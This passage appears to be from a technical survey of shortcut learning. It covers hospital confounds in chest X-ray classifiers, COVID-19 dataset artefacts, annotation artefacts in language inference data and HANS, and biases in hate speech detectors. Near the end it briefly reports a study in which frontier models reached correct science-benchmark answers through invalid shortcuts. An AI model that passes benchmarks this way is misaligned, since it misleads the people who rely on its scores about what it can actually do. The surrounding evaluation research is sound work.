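A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, because its style varies by hospital. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were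 each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network was detecting subtle differences in scanning, image processing and file compression.

The hospital must also predict the disease. The odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or about 0.52, at Mount Sinai and about 0.012 at NIH. Based on the hospital alone, an image from Mount Sinai therefore has about 43 times the odds of showing pneumonia as one from NIH. A network trained on the pooled images reduces its loss by adding about ln 43 ≈ 3.8 to the log-odds of pneumonia for every image that looks like Mount Sinai's. This is the same calculation as in the two-feature example for bird pictures, with the hospital in place of the shortcut a.

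The effect on the benchmark score is easy to work out. Take a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Let p be the share of the pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other images that do. If ties count as half, then

AUROC = ½(1 + p − q)

Applying each hospital's overall disease rate to the pooled test set gives p ≈ 0.92 and q ≈ 0.20, so the AUROC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and measured 0.861. The rule uses no information from the lungs, yet it scores higher on the pooled data than either single-hospital network does on its own hospital's images.

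Within one hospital the advantage disappears, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. That explains why the network trained on both hospitals did about as well at each of them separately as the single-hospital networks did. Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes from an inflated starting figure. Pooling the data did no visible harm at Indiana, where the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three, though with 39 cases that could be luck.

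To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in those rates. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both, pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
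| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal disease rates, the pooled score and the Indiana score were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the gap between the scores widened. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed the shortcut's correlation with the label while keeping the hospitals, the network and the overall disease rate the same.

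The Indiana column also suggests that the shortcut made the network worse at ranking Indiana images. Adding a constant to the score of every Indiana image would not have lowered the results in that column. Perhaps some Indiana images look more like Mount Sinai's than others do, which would add noise to the ranking, or perhaps the network learned less about lungs because it could already predict so much from the hospital. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the gap, since the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

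Training and deploying a network at one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency-department scans without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

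### COVID-19 datasets assembled from two sources

In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so developers commonly took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. In such data, the hospital an image came from always matched its label, so a network could learn to recognise the dataset without learning anything about the disease. Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account of the work by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The single-class datasets of jailbreaks and office emails have the same structure.

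DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built Dataset I in the usual way, taking COVID-19 images from one source and negative images from another. The COVID-19 images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays, gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and the negative images came from the 112,120 NIH X-rays. For Dataset II they looked for a cleaner combination and took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, all published by one research team.

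DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on Dataset I had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II. For networks trained on Dataset II, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on held-out images from Dataset II to 0.70 on Dataset I. They describe the first drop as a loss of half the predictive performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUROC of guessing. Training on the cleaner dataset evidently did not help. Its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive ones from several, over different years, and the networks could apparently use those differences to tell them apart.

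The size of the network did not explain the gap, since simpler networks, and even a logistic regression on fixed image features, showed a similar one. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the label might have changed its meaning between datasets. Images chosen for scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs.

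To see what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. Their method gradually blends a reference X-ray into the one being examined and adds up how much each pixel changes the score along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left-right markers, the image corners, the diaphragm or arrows drawn on the image, none of which a radiologist would normally use to diagnose COVID-19.

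A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not what would change its prediction. To find out, the researchers trained a second set of networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

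The researchers got their most direct evidence by editing images by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive X-ray and changed nothing else. The classifier's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about even. The log-odds for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%, so that prediction did not depend on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

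A test at another hospital would not catch every shortcut of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in patients' positioning in both of their datasets, so it could have contributed to the 0.76 as well as to the 0.992. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, where many X-rays show the chest tube that doctors inserted as treatment. A network that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

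### What has helped with X-rays

When an image's source perfectly predicts its label, standard statistical corrections can't separate signs of the disease from signs of the source. One popular approach trains a network to discard information about an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that on such data this would also discard information about the disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while better data had a sizable one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The equal-rates experiment of Zech and colleagues supports this, but the benchmark score falls from 0.899 to 0.739, and a developer has to accept the lower figure as the more accurate one.

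Careful collection seems to remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used detectors that each respond to one image property to test whether that property alone could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can't find a shortcut that nobody has built a detector for. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) identified a shortcut that is easy to overlook. In some collections, the pneumonia patients and the COVID-19 patients differed in age, so a classifier could use rib cage size to predict the diagnosis.

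Shortcut learning is still a problem in the field. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason for this and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. The pipeline gives developers statistics on an image collection and selects images for a person to check before training. As for harm to patients, DeGrave told the Allen School that the COVID-19 networks were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice, since doctors had a laboratory test.

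### Naming the dataset

Images from different hospitals are easy to tell apart, perhaps because hospitals use different machines. Ordinary photographs from different collections can also be told apart. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which collection an image came from, in an experiment they called "Name That Dataset". It did so much more accurately than chance. They also found that classifiers trained to recognise objects in one collection did poorly on others.

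The collections of that time were small, and researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied ones. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three of the newer collections, YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both from the wider web). They trained a network on a million images from each, then tested whether it could identify which dataset each new image came from. It was right for 84.7% of them, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a set of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. With all six at once, it was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

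People find the task hard. Liu and He gave it to 20 machine-learning researchers, who averaged 45.4% accuracy despite having unlimited time and free access to labelled training images. A developer who looks through two datasets and sees no difference therefore has little reason to believe that a network can't distinguish them.

File compression and similar traces explain only part of the result. The network still reached 68.4% accuracy when Liu and He shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, and more than 75% when they blurred the images or added noise. Memorisation does not explain the result either, because a network trained to tell apart three random parts of a single dataset did no better than chance on new images. Participants mentioned differences in content, such as people and scenery in YFCC and products on white backgrounds in DataComp, but Liu and He say it remains largely unclear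 what the network uses. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) investigated that question.

One variant of Liu and He's test closely resembles an activation probe. They took a network trained without labels on a different image collection, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier correctly identified which dataset an image came from 76.2% of the time, so the features contained information about dataset identity even though nobody had trained the network to represent it. Researchers now use the test to measure bias in many fields, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications to 15 public collections of brain scans and to language data.

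A high score on this test does not show that a classifier for another task uses a shortcut. Dataset identity offers no shortcut if every dataset has the same share of positive examples, as in the equal-rates experiment of Zech and colleagues. Combining datasets can even improve average performance. Liu and He trained networks on each of the six collections and on an equally large mixture of all six, and the mixture gave the best average result across the collections.

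### A drop with no known shortcut

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to eliminate the difference between datasets. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used to compare their networks for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to select those that showed each category, using instructions similar to the original ones.

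Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network on the old test set went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the order of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

With 10,000 images, chance could explain only a point or two of the drop. The slope of 1.11 means that recent improvements grew slightly on new images. They should have shrunk if researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set over the years, which was a more serious suspicion. Recht and colleagues concede, however, that tuning might have inflated every network's score by the same amount.

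Their explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it, and they used these shares to build three test sets from the same pool of photographs. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set whose shares best matched the original's, 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers selected most often. All three sets had correct labels. The rule for selecting images, which few people would think to report, thus changed accuracy by about 14 points, more than many of the drops that researchers attribute to shortcuts.

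It is still unclear what made the new images harder. On average, workers selected the images in the main new set slightly more often than the original ones (73% against 71%), so this difference can't explain the lower accuracy. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark they also rebuilt, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, so the difficulty seems to be specific to the networks. A stable ranking doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because networks that all use the same shortcut will lose accuracy together, much as the simple and complex COVID-19 networks did.

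The drops in the single-hospital pneumonia networks also have several possible causes. The Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, which could be due to a shortcut based on the department, looser labels or a different mix of patients. Zech and colleagues could attribute the gap in their pooled experiment to the hospital shortcut only because they had varied the disease rates themselves.

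## Language inference models that rely on word cues

A dataset can contain a shortcut even if all its examples come from one source, because the people who write the examples have habits. In 2018 two groups of researchers showed this for *natural language inference* (NLI). In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or leaves it open, which the datasets call "neutral". For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

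These sentences come from the instructions for SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) read the caption of a Flickr photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MNLI, a later dataset of about 425,000 pairs, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other genres.

### Predicting the label from half the input

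A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier trained on examples that lack something the task should require. For NLI, researchers remove the premise. Whether the pets are on a couch depends on the premise, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than always giving the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. Both models were given only the hypothesis, without the premise, and did far better than chance on the SNLI dataset.

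| Dataset | Most common label | Word counts, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their classifier on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label.

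Gururangan and colleagues call such clues *annotation artefacts*, patterns that come from the way people produced the data. Some are single words. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues analysed, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred in contradictions 88% of the time and "cat" 84%. "Tall" occurred in neutral examples 93% of the time, and "instrument" occurred in entailments 90% of the time.

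The workers' habits explain most of these words. To contradict a caption, workers could write that the person was asleep, which works for almost any photograph of an activity, or mention a cat, which works for any of the many pictures of dogs. To write an entailed sentence, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with a phrase containing "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail or motive that did not follow from the caption. Neutral hypotheses were therefore longer, with a median of nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, since the example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

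Deleting the giveaway examples is difficult because the classifier's accuracy comes from many small clues, since even the most revealing words are fairly rare. Deletion can also create new clues. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a classifier can learn that pattern instead.

Not every success on partial input is due to an artefact. On the SPR dataset, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). Many SPR hypotheses are claims about whether something in an event was sentient, existed beforehand or caused the event. The network could judge these correctly from general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which holds whatever the premise and would remain true in other datasets.

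### Whether models use the clues

A partial-input baseline can show that the data contains a clue, but not whether a model that reads both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. For MNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

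Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap is consistent with that, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. The models must still have made considerable use of the premise, because a model that used only the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard example wrong.

A failed partial-input baseline does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that some trivial patterns are visible only in the full input. In a few of their examples, the hypothesis that a boy is crying is a contradiction when the premise mentions a camera, presumably because people smile for cameras, and an entailment with other premises. The hypothesis alone does not reveal the label, but the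 combination of "crying" and "camera" does.

Sadhu and colleagues applied a partial-input baseline to safety data when they ran a word-counting classifier on cases without the regulation. Researchers have also used word counts to check datasets of harmful prompts. A high score is a reason to check whether a probe trained on the same data uses shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the probe does.

### HANS: examples that break the rule

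Researchers usually test whether a model uses a cue by giving it new examples in which the cue indicates the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for three rules based on overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only baseline could not have found these rules, because it is given only the hypothesis.

The rules work well on MNLI. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailments and 261 pairs with another label. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with one more crude rule.

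McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 pairs in their test set, HANS, from templates. For each rule, half the pairs are entailments, as the rule predicts, and half are not. They used plausible combinations of nouns and verbs, and only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MNLI training set. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, on MNLI, and it scored 84% on the MNLI test set. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

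| Rule | The premise is assumed to entail | Example where the rule misleads | BERT, rule correct | BERT, rule misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

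The split between BERT's six figures shows that the model answers "entailment" almost every time. Their average alone, about 55%, would look like guessing. Three older kinds of model scored between 1% and 11% on the misleading pairs.

The sentences are not too difficult for people, since three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and the other pairs (77%), so they were evidently not relying on word cues. BERT also seems able to represent the relevant grammar, since earlier work found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute its failure mainly to the training data, which did little to make the model use that grammar.

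The researchers retrained the models with 30,000 additional pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% as many as in the original training set. This raised BERT's HANS score to 100% without hurting its MNLI score. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT often, but not always, handled those correctly too. In one case, the only passive examples in the added data were non-entailments. BERT apparently replaced one shortcut with another, since it then got every entailed passive wrong, although it had got them all right before the retraining.

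Developers can't rely on ordinary benchmark scores to pick models that avoid such failures. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on one type of HANS pair, which swaps subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor").

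A test like HANS can only detect a shortcut that someone has already thought of. It also changes many things besides the cue, because its template sentences differ in style from MNLI's. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a more controlled test for models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. The test moves one cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the markers on two X-rays.

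### What pretraining changes

BERT did badly on HANS, but still better than most models without pretraining. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues tested this advantage more widely in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). For each of seven datasets, they trained models on one part or source and tested them on another. The table compares an LSTM with BERT Large and RoBERTa. The LSTM is an older type of network, which here started from ready-made word vectors. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. Scores on the similarity task are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and scores on reviews are percentages of correct answers.

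| Task | Trained on → tested on | LSTM | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Sentence similarity | Headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Positive or negative film review | Amateur reviews → short expert reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |

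The pretrained models usually lost much less, though they could still lose a lot, as the news row shows. Larger versions of the same model did not have smaller drops. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, judging by RoBERTa, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this can't be the whole explanation. Models that used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens still did worse than BERT, which was trained on roughly 3 billion.

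In one of these tests, a smaller BERT trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters. BERT models trained on MNLI nevertheless fail on HANS. The model probably did well on letters because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre under the same instructions, so the same shortcuts worked in all of them.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied how pretraining helps on HANS. A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% overall. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, BERT Large 71.4% and the larger RoBERTa 77.1%. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI's training set with complete word overlap and no entailment. They removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. Removing a small fraction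 of the data this way brought most of the pretrained models close to chance on HANS, while removing the same number of pairs at random did not.

This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the HANS scores alone, because the researchers varied how well the cue predicted the label, as Zech and colleagues did with disease rates. Pretraining helped the models learn more from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some. BERT also needed more training to learn from them. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when the MNLI score levelled off would have missed most of the gain on HANS.

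A few counterexamples in the training data are not always enough to stop a model from relying on word cues. Tu and colleagues also trained models to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using pairs from the website Quora, where questions with the same words are nearly always paraphrases. On a test set of pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped, the larger RoBERTa scored 39.5% and the BERT without pretraining 40.6%. The training data had 247 counterexamples, but the test pairs have more complex grammar than the HANS sentences, and models needed thousands of examples to learn them even when trained on them directly.

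Pretraining can also be a disadvantage. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust to noisy data than older types of models.

### Large language models

Developers now usually ask a large language model for an answer without training it on the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models on NLI examples from which they had removed all the nouns. People find many of the resulting sentences difficult or impossible to label. The researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that each model kept:

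R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 83% to 58% when chance is 33% therefore has an R of 50. The table compares MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, which left fewer simple cues for a model to use. RoBERTa is the only model in the table that was fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | R on MNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
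|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

A threshold problem caused part of each drop in raw accuracy. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference before calculating the model's R, which would otherwise have been 22. They could not correct the figures for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 because they did not have the necessary scores.

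The evidence suggests that the models did not recognise the damaged MNLI examples from pretraining, even though old benchmarks are widely available online. In public pretraining data for an earlier OLMo model, the researchers found the premises of 21% of MNLI examples and 72% of first-round ANLI examples. If memorisation explained the results, the MNLI share should have been the higher one. Models also did no better on damaged examples whose premises were in that data.

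For a cleaner test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new pairs, most with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. All eight models kept more of their performance without nouns on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs written to avoid cues. When the researchers instead removed function words such as "not" and "no", which carry many of the cues, the models kept more of their performance on the pairs written to avoid them.

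These results show that current models can pick up the old cues, even in sentences they have never seen, but not how much the models depend on those cues when the nouns are present. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say that this kind of robustness tells us more about the benchmark than about the model. Grok 4.7 may be an exception because it reasons before answering, but the evidence comes from one model and 400 examples per task.

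Other studies suggest that shortcut use in large language models goes beyond MNLI. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2024) found models relying on all three HANS rules. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on inferences from metaphors tended to be higher when the two sentences shared more words, although this is only a correlation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that frontier models sometimes reached correct answers on difficult science benchmarks through invalid shortcuts instead of the intended reasoning. Measures to block these shortcuts lowered the models' accuracy by varying amounts.

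Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove annotation artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on NLI data written by three language models, and the classifiers were again highly accurate. Classifiers trained on one model's data also did much better on the other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar artefacts. A classifier could therefore pass a test on a second synthetic dataset by relying on a shortcut that both datasets contain.

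## Text-based safety classifiers: hate speech detectors and guard models

The crowd workers who wrote the SNLI sentences left clues in them. Most datasets of abusive language contain posts that weren't written for the dataset, but the choice of which posts to collect also created shortcuts. Researchers measured these shortcuts in hate speech detectors several years before the first guard models appeared.

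### Keyword searches and prolific authors

Abuse is so rare that a random sample of posts contains too little of it to train a classifier. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that at most 3% of tweets are abusive. Some researchers supplement a random sample, for example with posts by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. Others search for posts containing keywords on subjects that attract abuse.

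The Waseem dataset consists of 16,165 tweets found through keyword searches, many of them about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in it therefore include "commentator", "announcer" and "football". In the Founta dataset, whose tweets are closer to a random sample, the words most strongly associated with abuse are insults.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the Waseem tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were.

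They also measured how well such classifiers transfer, using F1, which combines recall (R) with *precision* (P), the share of flagged examples that are truly harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for harmless ones, as a percentage. Random guessing on balanced data would score 50.

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on Founta | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Kumar |
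|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia, near-random) | 88.2 | – | 85.8 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta (Twitter, near-random) | 87.3 | 84.7 | – | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Waseem (Twitter, keyword search) | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | – | 55.2 |
| Kumar (Facebook, chosen pages) | 70.4 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 59.2 | – |

The two near-random datasets transfer well to each other, although one comes from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter. The two Twitter datasets transfer badly to each other, so a change of website does not explain the drop.

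Wiegand and colleagues conclude that the Waseem dataset's good in-distribution score comes from bias in the data. They tested this directly by deleting 25 topic words such as "football", which lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. That is much less than the drop when a classifier trained on Waseem is tested on other datasets, but the dataset certainly contains more topic words than those 25. Classifiers trained on other datasets do poorly on Waseem too, which suggests that its tweets are also hard to classify. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contain a word from a standard list of abusive terms, compared with 76% in Founta. The rest rely on things like sarcasm and stereotypes.

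The Waseem dataset had a second shortcut. One account wrote almost all of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) calculated in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that a rule recognising just two authors and labelling everyone else's tweets harmless would have an average F1 of 87%.

Arango and colleagues tried to replicate the two best published results on this dataset, both above 90%. They found that both teams had let test data into training, a fault known as *contamination*. Badjatiya and colleagues had computed their word features from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had made extra copies of the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. The table shows how each method's average F1 changed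 when Arango and colleagues corrected the fault and then ran harder tests.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, with contamination | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Contamination removed | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| A different dataset of tweets (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |

Contamination accounts for the first drop, of 15 to 20 points, but not the later ones, because by then the test tweets were new to the classifier. The size of the later drops is approximate, since the first two rows average over three classes and the last two over two. The third row is good evidence that the classifiers relied on features of particular authors, though these may have been favourite subjects as much as writing style. Holding out an author who wrote nearly all the racist tweets also removes most examples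 of racism from one side of the split.

The researchers then tried to repair the data by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets by other users from another dataset. The new training set was half the size of the old one, yet F1 for hateful tweets on SemEval rose from 21 to 53 for the first method and from 22 to 62 for the second.

Those figures overstate the improvement. With the first method, recall rose from 12.5% to 64.4%, but the false-positive rate rose from 4.1% to 57.6%. The classifier flagged far more text in both classes, perhaps because the new training set had a larger share of hateful tweets, and it separated the classes no better than before. The second method separated them somewhat better. Its recall rose from 13.2% to 87.3% and its false-positive rate from 6.5% to 67.5%, so the gap between the two rates widened from about 7 points to 20.

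### Identity terms

Some words predict abuse in almost any collection of online comments because they name the people abusers attack. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the same share holds for the whole dataset, then the probability that a comment containing the word is toxic is

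0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

Flagging a comment would be justified if the word were the only information available about it. The training data did contain harmless uses of the word, but apparently too few for the network to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, until each term was no more common in toxic text than in the data overall. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic, so nobody had to label them. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and classifiers could have learned length as another shortcut. As a control, they trained other networks with 4,620 random passages instead.

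To measure the effect, the researchers put 51 identity terms into the same toxic and harmless template sentences and computed the false-positive rate for each term. The total distance between these rates and the overall rate fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose slightly with the random ones. The two sets of networks differed only in which passages were added, so the shortage of harmless examples must have caused at least part of the bias.

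None of this showed in the ordinary benchmark score, AUROC on held-out comments, which was 0.960 for the original networks and 0.959 for the repaired ones.

The method shares a weakness with group DRO: someone must first list the terms. The added passages also all belong to one class and are written in an encyclopaedic style, so a network could have learned that encyclopaedic prose is harmless without changing how it treats the identity terms. The improvement on the templates, which don't read like an encyclopaedia, suggests that the network learned more than this.

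### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of check into a general test for hate speech detectors. It drew on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems remove posts by people who quote hateful remarks to object to them.

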